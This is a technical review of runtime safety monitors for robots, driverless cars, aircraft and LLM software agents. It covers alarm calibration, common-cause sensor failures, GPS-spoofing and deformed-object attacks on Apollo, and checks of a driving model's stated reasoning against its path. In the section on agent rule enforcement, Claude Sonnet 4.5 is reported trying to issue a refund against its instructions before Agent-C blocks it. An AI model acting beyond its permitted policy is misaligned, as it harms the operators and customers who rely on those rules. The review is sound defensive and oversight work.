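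On the block-pushing task, the prediction check was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. On the box task, two alternatives that test how well the policy can reconstruct its own actions had accuracies of 94% and 95%, compared with 96% for the prediction check.

Some simpler detectors flagged images unlike those from earlier successful runs. When the box had an unfamiliar size, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs, but these detectors raised a false alarm in every one of those successes. An unfamiliar situation is therefore poor evidence that the robot is failing.

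The real-world result is encouraging but rests on ten failed and ten successful runs. Catching all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The vision-language results also depend heavily on which model the researchers used. GPT-4o worked best on the box task, but it raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs on the covering task, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet there. If they chose each model by its test results, the figures somewhat overstate performance. Both models date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how well current ones would do.

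The vision-language model's alarms also came late. On the box task, they came after an average of 21 to 22 seconds, which seems to have been near the end of the run. The researchers tested the detectors on recordings, so these times don't appear to include the 14 seconds GPT-4o needed to respond.

Agia and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may fit neither of their two categories. They also cannot guarantee that Sentinel will catch a given share of failures, because they would need recordings of failed runs to set the limits for such a guarantee. Sentinel detects failures as they happen instead of predicting them.

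### Newer failure detectors

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a doctoral dissertation (Agia, 2026), makes Sentinel part of a wider approach. It adds a method for tracing a robot's successes and failures to the demonstrations that most influenced them, so that engineers can improve the training data. It also describes planners that estimate how likely a whole sequence of learned behaviours is to succeed. Even reliable behaviours can make an unreliable sequence. If each of a task's five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds only 59% of the time.

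Other recent detectors monitor vision-language-action models, which turn images and written instructions into actions. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) briefly describe three in *Drive the Thoughts*. *VLA-FAIL* checks for unusual values inside the network and, like Sentinel, for successive action sequences that don't match. *Progress Probes* estimates progress from the network's internal activity, which could avoid waiting for a separate model to analyse a video. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* learns signs of failure from recorded runs that each have a single label. If those labels mark success and failure, it needs examples of failed runs, unlike Sentinel.

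### Does the car follow its stated reasoning?

Some vision-language-action models for driving output a written explanation along with the planned path. Yu and colleagues tested whether a monitor can check the path against this text. If the text describes changing lanes because the car ahead is slow, but the path stays in the lane, the monitor should raise an alarm.

They studied Alpamayo 1.5, a model from the chip maker NVIDIA, in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. The model outputs a short text and a path for the next 6.4 seconds, up to ten times a second. The researchers collected 150 pairs of texts and paths and labelled them by hand.

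A text can serve as a rule only if it is correct. The researchers counted a text as reliable if the camera images supported its claims, the manoeuvre it proposed was safe and its reason justified that manoeuvre. Only 100 of the 150 texts met all three conditions. Most of the others contained claims that the images did not support, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Just 16 of the 42 texts about lane changes were reliable.

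In 26 of the 100 reliable pairs, the path did not match the text. Yu and colleagues built three monitors to find these:

- A rule-based monitor uses about 200 phrases to translate the text into standard actions, such as a left turn. It applies limits on speed, acceleration and curvature to translate the path into the same set of actions, then compares the two.
- A second monitor gives the text and the path's coordinates and speeds to a judge, usually a large language model, which rates the match from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm.
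- A lane-aware monitor also tells the judge where the path lies relative to the centre of the lane, using a detailed map.

One pair of text and path shows why the map helps. The text announced a small move to the left to avoid a trash bin, and the car did move left relative to the lane's centre, from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left. But the road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading. Without the map, the coordinates would seem to contradict the text.

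| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
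| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

The lane information improved the F1 score for all four judges. With it, even the small Qwen3.5-4B scored higher than Claude Opus 5.5 did with coordinates alone. But none of the judges received the positions of other vehicles. For a stated plan to keep the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, Qwen3.5-4B classified mild acceleration as a mismatch, although the human label was "consistent".

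If a controller produces ten plans a second, a monitor has 0.1 seconds to check each one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could check only about one plan in 38, and a car at 20 m/s would travel 75 m during each check. Jev 1.14 came close to the required speed because it outputs a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text, but it raised a false alarm on 30% of the consistent pairs. The rule-based monitor was easily fast enough but missed most mismatches.

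Another option is to require two consecutive alarms. With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches the monitor caught from 88% to 60%.

The human labels are uncertain. One person labelled most of the pairs, and a second independently labelled only ten. They agreed on all ten about whether the text matched the path, but on only 14 of 18 pairs from a separate set of hazardous scenes.

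### Inconsistent and unsafe paths

A path is consistent if it matches the text, and safe if it would not create a hazard on the road. If the text describes an upcoming lane change and the car stays safely in its lane, the path is inconsistent but safe. A path that moves left for an overtaking manoeuvre planned in the text is consistent but unsafe if another car is approaching in that lane.

Consistency and safety were still related in Yu and colleagues' data. Seven of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 consistent ones (3%). If the two properties were unrelated, a pattern this strong would arise by chance in only about one in 1,000 samples. The 27% is less certain because, with 26 cases, the true share could be from about 12% to 48%.

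With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the lane-aware monitor flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple proximity monitor, which raised an alarm if another road user was in the area the car could reach within two seconds, flagged four unsafe paths and 33 safe ones. Comparing the text with the path therefore seems to give useful information about danger, although most of the alarms were for safe paths, and better safety monitors might narrow the gap.

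These results cover only the texts that people had judged reliable, and a deployed monitor has no way to identify unreliable texts while the car is driving. The 50 pairs with unreliable texts included another eight unsafe paths. The tests also used recorded plans, so they don't show whether acting on the alarms would prevent crashes. A direct check on the path, such as the safe-distance formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, doesn't depend on the text.

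### Rules for software agents

Temporal rules also apply to software agents, which are language models that act by calling tools, for example to look up an order or send money. The record of these calls is a trace, like a drone's. A call can be harmless in itself but wrong at a particular point in the sequence. For example, an agent should not show a customer's order before checking who is asking.

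A rule can also limit the rate of calls, for example to five refunds an hour. The monitor stores the times of the last five refunds and blocks a sixth while the oldest is less than an hour old. This would stop an agent that repeats a permitted refund a hundred times. The experiments described here mainly concern the order and content of calls, so they provide little evidence about rate limits.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user first. The checks take milliseconds.

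Rules in the same language can also restrict a robot's actions. In one simulated task, the robot is told to fill a mug with water, pick it up, find a laptop and pour. Each action is ordinary on its own, but a rule stops the robot from pouring unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet. Without rules, the robot completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules, it completed none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%.

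Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from detailed descriptions of the dangers in the test, so the result shows that the language can express such rules but not that engineers would foresee new dangers. In a test with an agent that writes and runs programs, the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless. When OpenAI's o1 language model wrote the rules from a sample of risky cases, they caught 87% of the remaining risky cases.

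*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which focuses on the sequence of an agent's tool calls. For example, one rule allows an agent to look up a user's order only if it has already identified the user and the order belongs to that user. When the language model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and checks for violations with a solver, a program that tests whether logical conditions can all hold. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C blocks it before it runs and has the model generate another. Rules can also require a later call, and an agent can finish normally only after making every required call.

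Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service tasks. The table shows the results for 115 retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, an open language model. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge whether each call follows a written policy.

| Safeguard | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 26% |
| DynaGuard | 77% | 10% |
| AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
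| Agent-C | 100% | 53% |

Agent-C's perfect score in the first column is unsurprising, because it blocks every call that violates its rules, and those rules encode the policies used in the test. The second column is better evidence that it is useful. Blocking a bad call and asking for another apparently helps the model find a permitted way to finish the task. Agent-C did not have the advantage in every case, since AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks with the same model (39% compared with 36%). AgentSpec's scores also depend on how well Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into its language.

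Larger models also broke the rules. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them in 77% of runs and GPT-5 in 84%. In one test, a user demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the credit card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, against its instructions. Agent-C compared the requested payment method with the one in the order record and blocked the refund.

Software agents are easier to monitor than robots in two ways. Their traces record each call exactly, without sensor noise, and they can usually wait for the monitor's verdict before acting. Kamath and colleagues gave their solver up to two minutes per check. A car moving at 20 m/s would travel 2.4 km in that time.

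## When can steady and agreeing readings still be wrong?

Temporal and cross-sensor checks accept readings that change plausibly and agree with each other. Agreement is evidence that the readings are right only if the sensors' errors are independent. If a broken altimeter is equally likely to show any height from 0 to 100 m, and the monitor accepts differences of up to 1 m, two altimeters that break independently agree by chance only about 2% of the time. But when a single cause makes both read 20 m too high, they agree every time.

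### Shared errors cancel out

Suppose a survey drone without a rangefinder calculates its height above the ground in two ways. It subtracts the ground's elevation m, which it takes from a map, from its barometric altitude b and from its satellite altitude s. The monitor then compares the two heights:

(b − m) − (s − m) = b − s

Two estimates of height above ground can agree and still be wrong if both subtract ground elevation taken from the same map. If the map's elevation is 5 m too low, both heights are 5 m too high, and the residual between them stays near zero because the map error cancels out. Over level ground the error is constant, so a temporal check misses it too. A rangefinder would reveal the error because it doesn't use the map.

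A shared clock can hide an error in the same way. If a car's clock timestamps every camera and lidar reading 0.2 seconds too late, the software treats old readings as new. At 20 m/s, an obstacle ahead is then 4 m closer than both sensors indicate. Because the sensors still agree with each other, detecting the error requires a second clock.

### The common-cause calculation

Suppose an aircraft has three sensors for the same quantity, and each fails on a given flight with probability p = 0.0001. If the failures are independent, a particular pair fails with probability p². There are three pairs, so the chance that at least two sensors fail is about 3p², or 3 in 100 million.

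Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. This common-cause fault has a probability of 0.05 × 0.0001, or 5 in a million. That is about 170 times the figure for independent failures. If β is the shared fraction, the chance that at least two sensors fail is approximately

βp + 3(1 − β)²p²

| Shared fraction β | Double failures per million flights, p = 0.0001 | Double failures per million flights, p = 0.00001 |
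|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 |

Making each sensor ten times more reliable reduces double failures a hundredfold if the sensors fail independently, but only about tenfold if even 0.5% of failures are shared. Adding sensors of the same kind helps even less. With five sensors, the chance that three or more fail independently is about 1 in 100 billion, but the chance of a shared failure is still 5 in a million.

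The difference is even larger for errors that a monitor doesn't detect, because two sensors that fail independently usually disagree, and the monitor can detect the disagreement. If only 2% of such pairs agree by chance, as with the altimeters, and shared failures always agree, the factor of 170 grows to more than 8,000.

A shared fraction of 5% is plausible. The industrial standard IEC 61508 lists 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment, according to *the importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, a page by the safety consultancy exida. These are general planning values, so the true fraction for a particular set of sensors could fall outside these ranges.

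### Two frozen sensors near Pamplona

BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes an Airbus A321 that took off from Bilbao in the rain on 5 November 2014. About eight minutes later, at roughly 19,500 feet and −35 °C, two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze. The first stayed at 4.2° and the second at 4.6°.

Both values were ordinary, and they differed by only 0.4°. The Boeing 737 MAX's revised software would have accepted them, because it allows differences of up to 5.5°.

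The A321 prevents stalls by lowering its nose when the angle of attack exceeds a limit. This limit falls as the aircraft's Mach number rises, so a constant reading can end up above it. By 08:03:52, the aircraft had reached Mach 0.675 and the limit had fallen to 4.2°. The flight computers calculated an angle 0.3° above the limit. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot at that moment, the stall protection became active and pushed the nose down.

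The co-pilot pulled the sidestick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the nose kept dropping, and the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the descent began. The crew then had to keep pulling back on the stick for almost an hour. Technicians on the ground looked at the transmitted sensor values and suggested that the first two sensors might be frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off the unit that processed the second sensor's data. This disabled the protection, and they later landed safely.

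The computers rejected the third sensor at 08:04:54, about a minute after the nose started to drop, so the rejection didn't cause the descent. As long as the first two sensors passed the comparison, the computers used only those two for control.

The comparison was biased towards the two frozen sensors because it measured how far each sensor was from the average of all three. Suppose the true angle was 1.4° and the third sensor reported it correctly. The average of 4.2°, 4.6° and 1.4° is 3.4°, so the frozen sensors are 0.8° and 1.2° away from it and the working one is 2° away. Whenever two sensors agree on a wrong value, the third is the furthest from the average.

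A temporal check could have flagged both sensors during the climb, nearly six minutes before the descent, by raising an alarm whenever a measured angle stayed constant for a minute while the aircraft's speed or pitch changed. When the nose dropped, the first sensor's reading had been constant for nearly eight minutes and the second's for nearly seven.

The condition about speed or pitch is there because the angle of attack can be almost constant in steady cruise. When speed changes, the angle has to change too, because lift at a given altitude is roughly proportional to the square of the speed times the angle of attack, measured from the angle that gives no lift. If the aircraft flies 10% faster with the same lift, the angle must fall by about 17%, for example from 4.5° to 3.7°.

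Comparing the sensors with the aircraft's motion would have worked less well. In still air with the wings level, the angle of attack is the pitch angle minus the climb angle. Just before the descent, the pitch was 4.5° and the aircraft was climbing at 500 to 800 feet per minute. At about 200 m/s, this gives an angle of attack of roughly 3.3° to 3.8°. That is only about 1° below the frozen values, and a vertical wind of 2 m/s would account for more than half of the difference. The same calculation gives about 2° during the descent, which contradicts the frozen values much more clearly, but the nose was already down by then.

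### Fixing the frozen-sensor problem

In December 2014, Airbus told pilots to switch off two of the three air data units if this happened again. It then changed the software. According to a rule summary from the US Department of Transportation, new monitoring for the A320 family, which includes the A321, should detect blocked sensors better, even when several are blocked at once.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0246R1* (2018), from the European aviation safety regulator, reports that the first version of similar monitoring on the larger A330 missed some blockages, so Airbus had to develop another. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further upgrade for the A320 family, which affected 1,250 aircraft registered in the United States and cost up to $8,225 for each. These repeated upgrades suggest that making a rule for frozen sensors reliable is much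 harder than stating it.

### Maintenance, drawings and software

A single maintenance job can make two sensors vulnerable to the same cold air. In an earlier case near Perpignan, France, in 2008, the first two angle-of-attack sensors of an A320 stopped moving. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered them when the aircraft was rinsed three days before, and it later froze.

Incorrect maintenance instructions can also cause several sensors to share an error. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0241* (2025) warns that, from 2008 to January 2024, Airbus's technical website had drawings with incorrect data for the mounting plates of all three angle-of-attack sensors on the A330 and A340. A mechanic who followed the drawings could have left a sensor giving erroneous data that the aircraft would not detect. If an operator finds two or more affected plates, it must contact Airbus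 before the next flight. With one affected plate, the aircraft can fly for a limited time under the rules for an inoperative sensor.

Two copies of a program make the same mistake on the same input, so comparing them cannot reveal a flaw in the program's design. In November 2025, Airbus recalled around 6,000 A320s because intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* reports that most of the aircraft could return to an earlier software version. The recall is evidence that many aircraft shared a weakness, but it doesn't show that several computers on one aircraft failed together.

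### Taking over a position estimate

An attacker can deliberately make wrong readings agree, which happens only occasionally by accident. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied driverless cars that combine satellite positions, motion measurements and lidar. The lidar software finds the car's position by matching its scans to a detailed map. A Kalman filter merges the three sources into one estimate and rejects any measurement too far from it. Engineers had widely expected this combination to protect cars against false satellite signals, because the lidar would disagree with them.

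Shen and colleagues used a recorded drive to test how false satellite signals affect the fusion software of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. In 71% of cases, even the most damaging signals moved the software's position estimate by less than 50 cm, while driving the car off the road takes more than 90 cm. But at times, noise increased the uncertainty that the software assigned to its own estimate and to the lidar. False satellite positions then had more influence, and the error grew exponentially.

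Once false satellite signals have shifted the position estimate far enough, the filter rejects the correct lidar position. Suppose the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the lidar position has one of 0.05 m. Their difference then has a standard deviation of about 0.11 m. A common limit for the chi-squared test rejects anything beyond 1.96 standard deviations, which is 0.22 m here. If the false signals have shifted the estimate by 0.5 m, the lidar looks faulty and the satellite receiver looks healthy, because the filter checks both against the estimate that the attacker has shifted. Shen and colleagues call this a take-over effect.

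This is faster than the slow drift that cumulative sums are meant to limit. Across six recordings, attacks given up to two minutes moved the estimate far enough to take the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%, taking less than 35 seconds on average. However, these rates come from the attack settings that worked best on each recording. With settings chosen beforehand on other recordings, the rates averaged 84% and 81%.

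The researchers also ran the attack in a simulator with the complete Apollo system, and the car hit a barrier or a traffic sign. They did not attack real cars on the road. Apollo's was the only production-grade fusion software they tested, so the results are weak evidence of how often the attack would work against other companies' cars.

### An object that camera and lidar both miss

False satellite signals directly affect one sensor. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) looked for an object that would deceive two sensors at once. Stickers change how an object looks to a camera but hardly affect lidar. Changing its shape affects both, so the researchers used a computer to design slightly deformed objects, such as a traffic cone that looks worn or broken.

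Deformed objects went undetected in more than 90% of tests that combined them with real driving scenes. In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit a deformed cone in all 100 runs and stopped for a normal cone in all 100. According to the logs, both the camera and lidar networks missed the deformed cone in every frame, so cross-sensor and temporal checks would have found no inconsistency.

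Tests with physical objects support part of this result. A lidar on a real vehicle recorded a deformed cube 75 cm wide, and Apollo's lidar network detected it in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a normal cube. Camera and lidar together missed a small printed cone at 18 of 20 positions on a model road. With only 20 positions, the true miss rate could be as low as 68%. The positions also represented only distances of 3 to 3.5 m from the car. Cao and colleagues did not test the whole attack on a moving driverless car. Their method also assumes that the attacker fully knows the detection software, although objects designed for one system worked against another about 75% of the time.

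Both experiments used versions of Apollo that are now several years old, so they are better evidence that several sensors can be deceived together than of how current cars would perform. Researchers still study the problem, and the full title of one survey, *SoK* (2026), calls multi-sensor fusion an "emerging threat" in the security of driverless cars.

### Sensors that fail for different reasons

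In the calculation for three sensors, lowering the shared fraction from 5% to 0.5% makes double failures about ten times rarer, which suggests reducing that fraction before adding more sensors. Using sensors with different designs can reduce it, if they also fail for different reasons. All three angle-of-attack sensors on the A321 near Pamplona had the same part number. In one combination that EASA later accepted for the A330, that type is allowed only as the standby sensor, and the two main sensors are of another type.

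Different sensors are harder to compare, though, and their errors aren't guaranteed to be independent. Cao and colleagues expect that adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at other angles, would make their attack harder, but they don't think radar would fundamentally solve the problem. An object's shape also affects radar, and radar systems also use neural networks to detect objects.

Making the existing networks more robust helped only somewhat. Smoothing the camera and lidar data reduced the attack's success to 66% without making normal cones harder to detect. Retraining one camera network with deceptive examples reduced it to 69%. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can probably design an attack that works despite it.

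A simpler lidar check might help more, because the deformed cone still reflects laser pulses. A monitor could brake the car for any solid cluster of points above the road, without using a neural network to classify it. Cao and colleagues did not test this check, and it would probably also make the car brake for drifting leaves and spray from other vehicles.

### Test signals

A controller can also test its sensors by making small, deliberate movements that an attacker can't predict. If a drone rises and sinks by 0.1 m in a random pattern, a working altimeter must show the same pattern. A frozen sensor or a recording played back by an attacker won't show it.

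The monitor multiplies each height deviation by the known movement at that moment and averages the results. For a working sensor, the average should be 0.1² = 0.01 m². For a replayed recording, it should be zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1σ/√n after n readings, where σ is the standard deviation of the sensor's noise. If σ is 0.5 m and the readings are independent, separating the two cases by five standard deviations takes 625 readings, or about a minute at ten readings a second. Doubling the movement cuts this to about 16 seconds, but it uses more energy and any passengers would notice the movement.

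Test signals do not reveal a constant offset, because a sensor that reads 5 m too high still follows every movement. The attacker in Shen and colleagues' study could probably also pass such a test, because the attacker tracks the car's real position and adds an error to it. The false positions would therefore include most of the test movement.

### Longer memory

Longer records help monitors detect faults that develop gradually or freeze a sensor's reading. Near Pamplona, the frozen readings could easily have looked like steady flight in a record of only the last two seconds, but a monitor with several minutes of data could have compared them with large changes in speed and altitude.

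A long record of readings is useful only if the monitor has something reliable to compare it with. An inertial unit can calculate position without outside signals, but its errors grow quickly. If its acceleration is wrong by 0.01 m/s², the calculated position is off by ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5 m after ten seconds and by 18 m after a minute. A car that has to detect a 90 cm shift can therefore rely on such a unit for only about 13 seconds.

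In the attacks on position estimates, a monitor would have to act within seconds. It could raise an alarm when the filter keeps rejecting the lidar, or compare the lidar and satellite positions directly, which keeps the corrupted estimate out of the test. But lidar positions are less reliable in rain or fog or when the map is out of date, so the alarm could also go off when there is no attack.

### Facts that are hard to fake

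Some checks use evidence that an attacker can't change by transmitting a signal. Both attacks that Shen and colleagues studied make the car leave its lane, so a camera that tracks lane markings should detect the departure. Many cars already had such cameras in 2020, but Apollo used lane detection only to calibrate its camera, and Autoware, another open-source driving system, didn't use it at all.

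This check can also raise false alarms, because cars change lanes on purpose and markings can be worn or missing. An attacker may also be able to deceive the lane camera, but would have to attack a second system at the same time. Shen and colleagues consider the approach promising but did not measure how well it works.

Satellite operators could instead add cryptographic signatures that let a receiver recognise genuine signals. This would stop an attacker from inventing signals, but the attacker could still record genuine ones and retransmit them. It also requires changes to satellites and receivers.

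Even with a perfect detector, the car could still lack a reliable position, because lane markings show where it is between the lines but give little information about how far along the road it is. It may then be unable to find the hard shoulder and could end up stopping in a motorway lane.

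## How are alarm limits set, and what should follow an alarm?

A car that stops in a motorway lane may be in more danger than one that keeps driving, so a false alarm can do harm, just as a missed detection can. When engineers set an alarm limit, they have to weigh how often each error happens and how much harm it does. They also need a response that the machine can complete in time.

### Weighing the two errors

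Recordings of normal operation show how often a limit would cause false alarms. Real faults are usually too rare to show how many the limit would catch, so engineers inject artificial ones, for example by adding a bias to a recorded signal.

Suppose a fault happens once every 10,000 hours, and a false alarm does one unit of harm, such as the delay from a needless stop. The table uses illustrative figures to compare three limits over 10,000 hours.

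| Limit | False alarms | Faults missed | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 | Total cost if a miss costs 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 1% | 1,001 | 1,010 | 2,000 |
| Middle | 100 | 5% | 105 | 150 | 5,100 |
| High | 10 | 20% | 30 | 210 | 20,010 |

The high limit is best if a missed fault is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but the low limit is best if a missed fault is 100,000 times as bad.

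The harm an error causes also depends on the situation. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) point out that a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp might not behave any differently, while missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic. They suggest using hazard analysis to find the situations where errors are dangerous, then designing monitors for them.

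Both inputs to the calculation are uncertain. Engineers can inject only the faults they have thought of. And to show with 95% confidence that false alarms happen at most once per 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 hours of normal operation with no false alarms.

### Why most alarms can be false

The middle limit catches 95% of faults and causes one false alarm per 100 hours. The fault itself occurs on average once per 10,000 hours. Over that time, the monitor raises an average of 0.95 real alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 0.9% of alarms (0.95/100.95) are real.

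Catching every fault would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Half the alarms would be real only if false alarms became as rare as real ones, at about one every 10,500 hours.

The base rate, meaning how common dangerous cases are, has the same effect in experiments with RiskMonitor. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this neural network, which predicts whether a driving system's planned path would bring the car within 1 m of another road user. The researchers trained and tested it separately on recorded drives and on simulated hazardous scenes. The table shows the results for one driving system at an alarm limit that catches 70% of the dangerous plans.

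| Test data | Plans that were dangerous | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | 8% | 37% |
| Simulated hazardous scenes | 50% | 90% |

These figures imply that the monitor flagged about 10% of the safe plans on the recorded drives and 8% in the simulator. It was therefore about equally good at distinguishing safe plans from dangerous ones in both settings, and most of the difference in the last column comes from how common dangerous plans were in each.

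The researchers also counted whole episodes, because one hazard usually triggers several alarms in a row. Across four driving systems, the monitor caught only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes when its limit allowed one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% when it allowed one every 30 seconds. The recorded drives totaled only 50 minutes, too little to measure the monitor's performance at a more practical rate, such as one false alarm per hour.

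### Combining monitors

Suppose each monitor catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal runs, and the monitors' errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Faults caught | Normal runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 80% | 1% |
| Either of two monitors | 96% | 2% |
| Both of two monitors | 64% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three monitors | 90% | 0.03% |

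With two monitors, accepting an alarm from either one increases both detections and false alarms, while requiring them to agree reduces both. A two-out-of-three vote detects more and raises fewer false alarms than a single monitor, but only if the monitors' errors are independent enough.

Combining monitors helps most when they detect different faults. Yu and colleagues tested their monitors, which compare a driving model's stated reasoning with its planned path, on 15 unsafe plans from hazardous scenes. In five of these plans, the stated reasoning matched the path, so there was no mismatch to detect. The monitors raised at most two alarms on those five, and only by chance.

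### Tests of monitors for learned perception

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors for a neural network that locates the runway in images taken during landing:

- The position monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range for which engineers designed the system.
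- The image monitor compares brightness and three other properties of the image with the training images.
- The internal monitor looks for values inside the network that differ from those it produced when it was right.

The system, tested on 2,212 synthetic images, rejects an image if any monitor raises an alarm. The first two columns of results show shares of all images, and the last column is derived from the published figures.

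| Monitors | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Rejected images that contained an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0% | – |
| Position only | 16% | 16% | 22% |
| Image only | 16% | 15% | 21% |
| Internal only | 16% | 7% | 38% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31% | 24% |

Using all three monitors halves missed errors, but the aircraft also loses nearly a third of its images, even though the network handled them correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that such losses are too high for safety-critical use.

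The network made an error in 20% of the images, so rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column. The position and image monitors were therefore hardly better than chance at finding errors in this test. This is partly by design for the position monitor, which enforces the operating conditions whether or not the network would have been right.

The image monitor was more useful when the researchers degraded the images. With the strongest random noise, the network failed on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught every failure, but only because it rejected every image. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught only 16% of the failures, probably because this blur hardly changes the four properties the monitor measures.

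Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the literature doesn't yet establish which methods work, because researchers evaluate them differently and get conflicting results. In an earlier benchmark by members of the same group, several methods did poorly despite good results in their original papers. Many of these methods flag inputs unlike the training data, but a network can handle such inputs correctly and can also fail on images similar to those it was trained on.

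*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found some support for an earlier claim that monitors of a network's inputs may do no better than random ones. In a car, false alarms from input monitors would often force the driver to take over. The paper's own monitor, which uses rules that people can read, rejected far fewer correct results and left a similar amount of danger. This is promising, but the researchers tested it only on the driving function they built it for.

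### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction, which several of the monitors in earlier sections use, offers a way to set a limit with a known bound on false alarms. For a monitor that gives higher scores to more suspicious behaviour, it works as follows:

1. Record n runs in which nothing goes wrong, and don't use them to train the monitor.
2. Calculate the monitor's score at every moment and keep the highest score from each run.
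3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the largest acceptable share of false alarms, α. Calculate (n + 1)(1 − α), round it up to a whole number k, and use the k-th lowest score as the limit.

With 99 runs and α = 5%, k is 95. A new normal run from the same conditions exceeds the limit only if its highest score ranks in the top five of all 100 runs, including the new one, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

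Using n + 1 instead of n matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, taking 95% of 20 gives the 19th score, which a new run exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. Taking 95% of 21 and rounding up gives the 20th score, which a new run exceeds with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, omits this correction and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

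A single limit for the whole run can be too high for most of it. If a robot's normal score is about 0.2 while it reaches for an object and 0.6 while it grips, a constant limit has to be above 0.6, so it could miss serious problems during the reach. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a limit that changes during the run. It calculates the average score at each step from one group of successful runs, then uses a second group to set how far above this average the limit sits.

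The bound covers only false alarms, so a monitor that gives random scores can satisfy it and still be useless at finding faults. The bound also applies per run, not per hour, so a robot that repeats a one-minute task all day could average three false alarms an hour with α = 5%. Engineers need at least 9,999 normal runs to lower the bound to one false alarm in 10,000 runs.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of runs that engineers might have recorded. With 99 runs per set, about one set in 20 gives a limit so low that the true false-alarm rate is above 9%.

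Combining monitors weakens the bound on false alarms. *ReAP* (2026) separately calibrates two parts of a robot monitor, one that detects failures and one that predicts them. Either part can raise the alarm, so if each has a 5% bound, the bound for both together is 10%. Calibrating each to 2.5% brings the total back to 5%, but this raises the alarm limits, so the monitor catches fewer failures.

### When conditions change

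The bound no longer holds if new runs differ from the recorded ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which studies a two-armed robot, lists wear, sensor drift, and changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour as possible causes of such differences. If the highest scores follow a bell curve and wear raises them all by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 26%.

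Some differences between calibration and deployment do less harm. *ConfGuard* (2026) uses simulated fleets of machines to test a monitor for AI agents that plan maintenance. The monitor was meant to raise false alarms in at most 5% of the time windows from healthy machines. When the calibration fleet matched the deployment fleet, the average false-alarm rate was between 2.1% and 3.4%. When the monitor was calibrated on machines with a smooth pattern of operation and then used on machines that switched between operating regimes, the average rose only to 4.0%, but one of the ten repetitions reached 6.1%.

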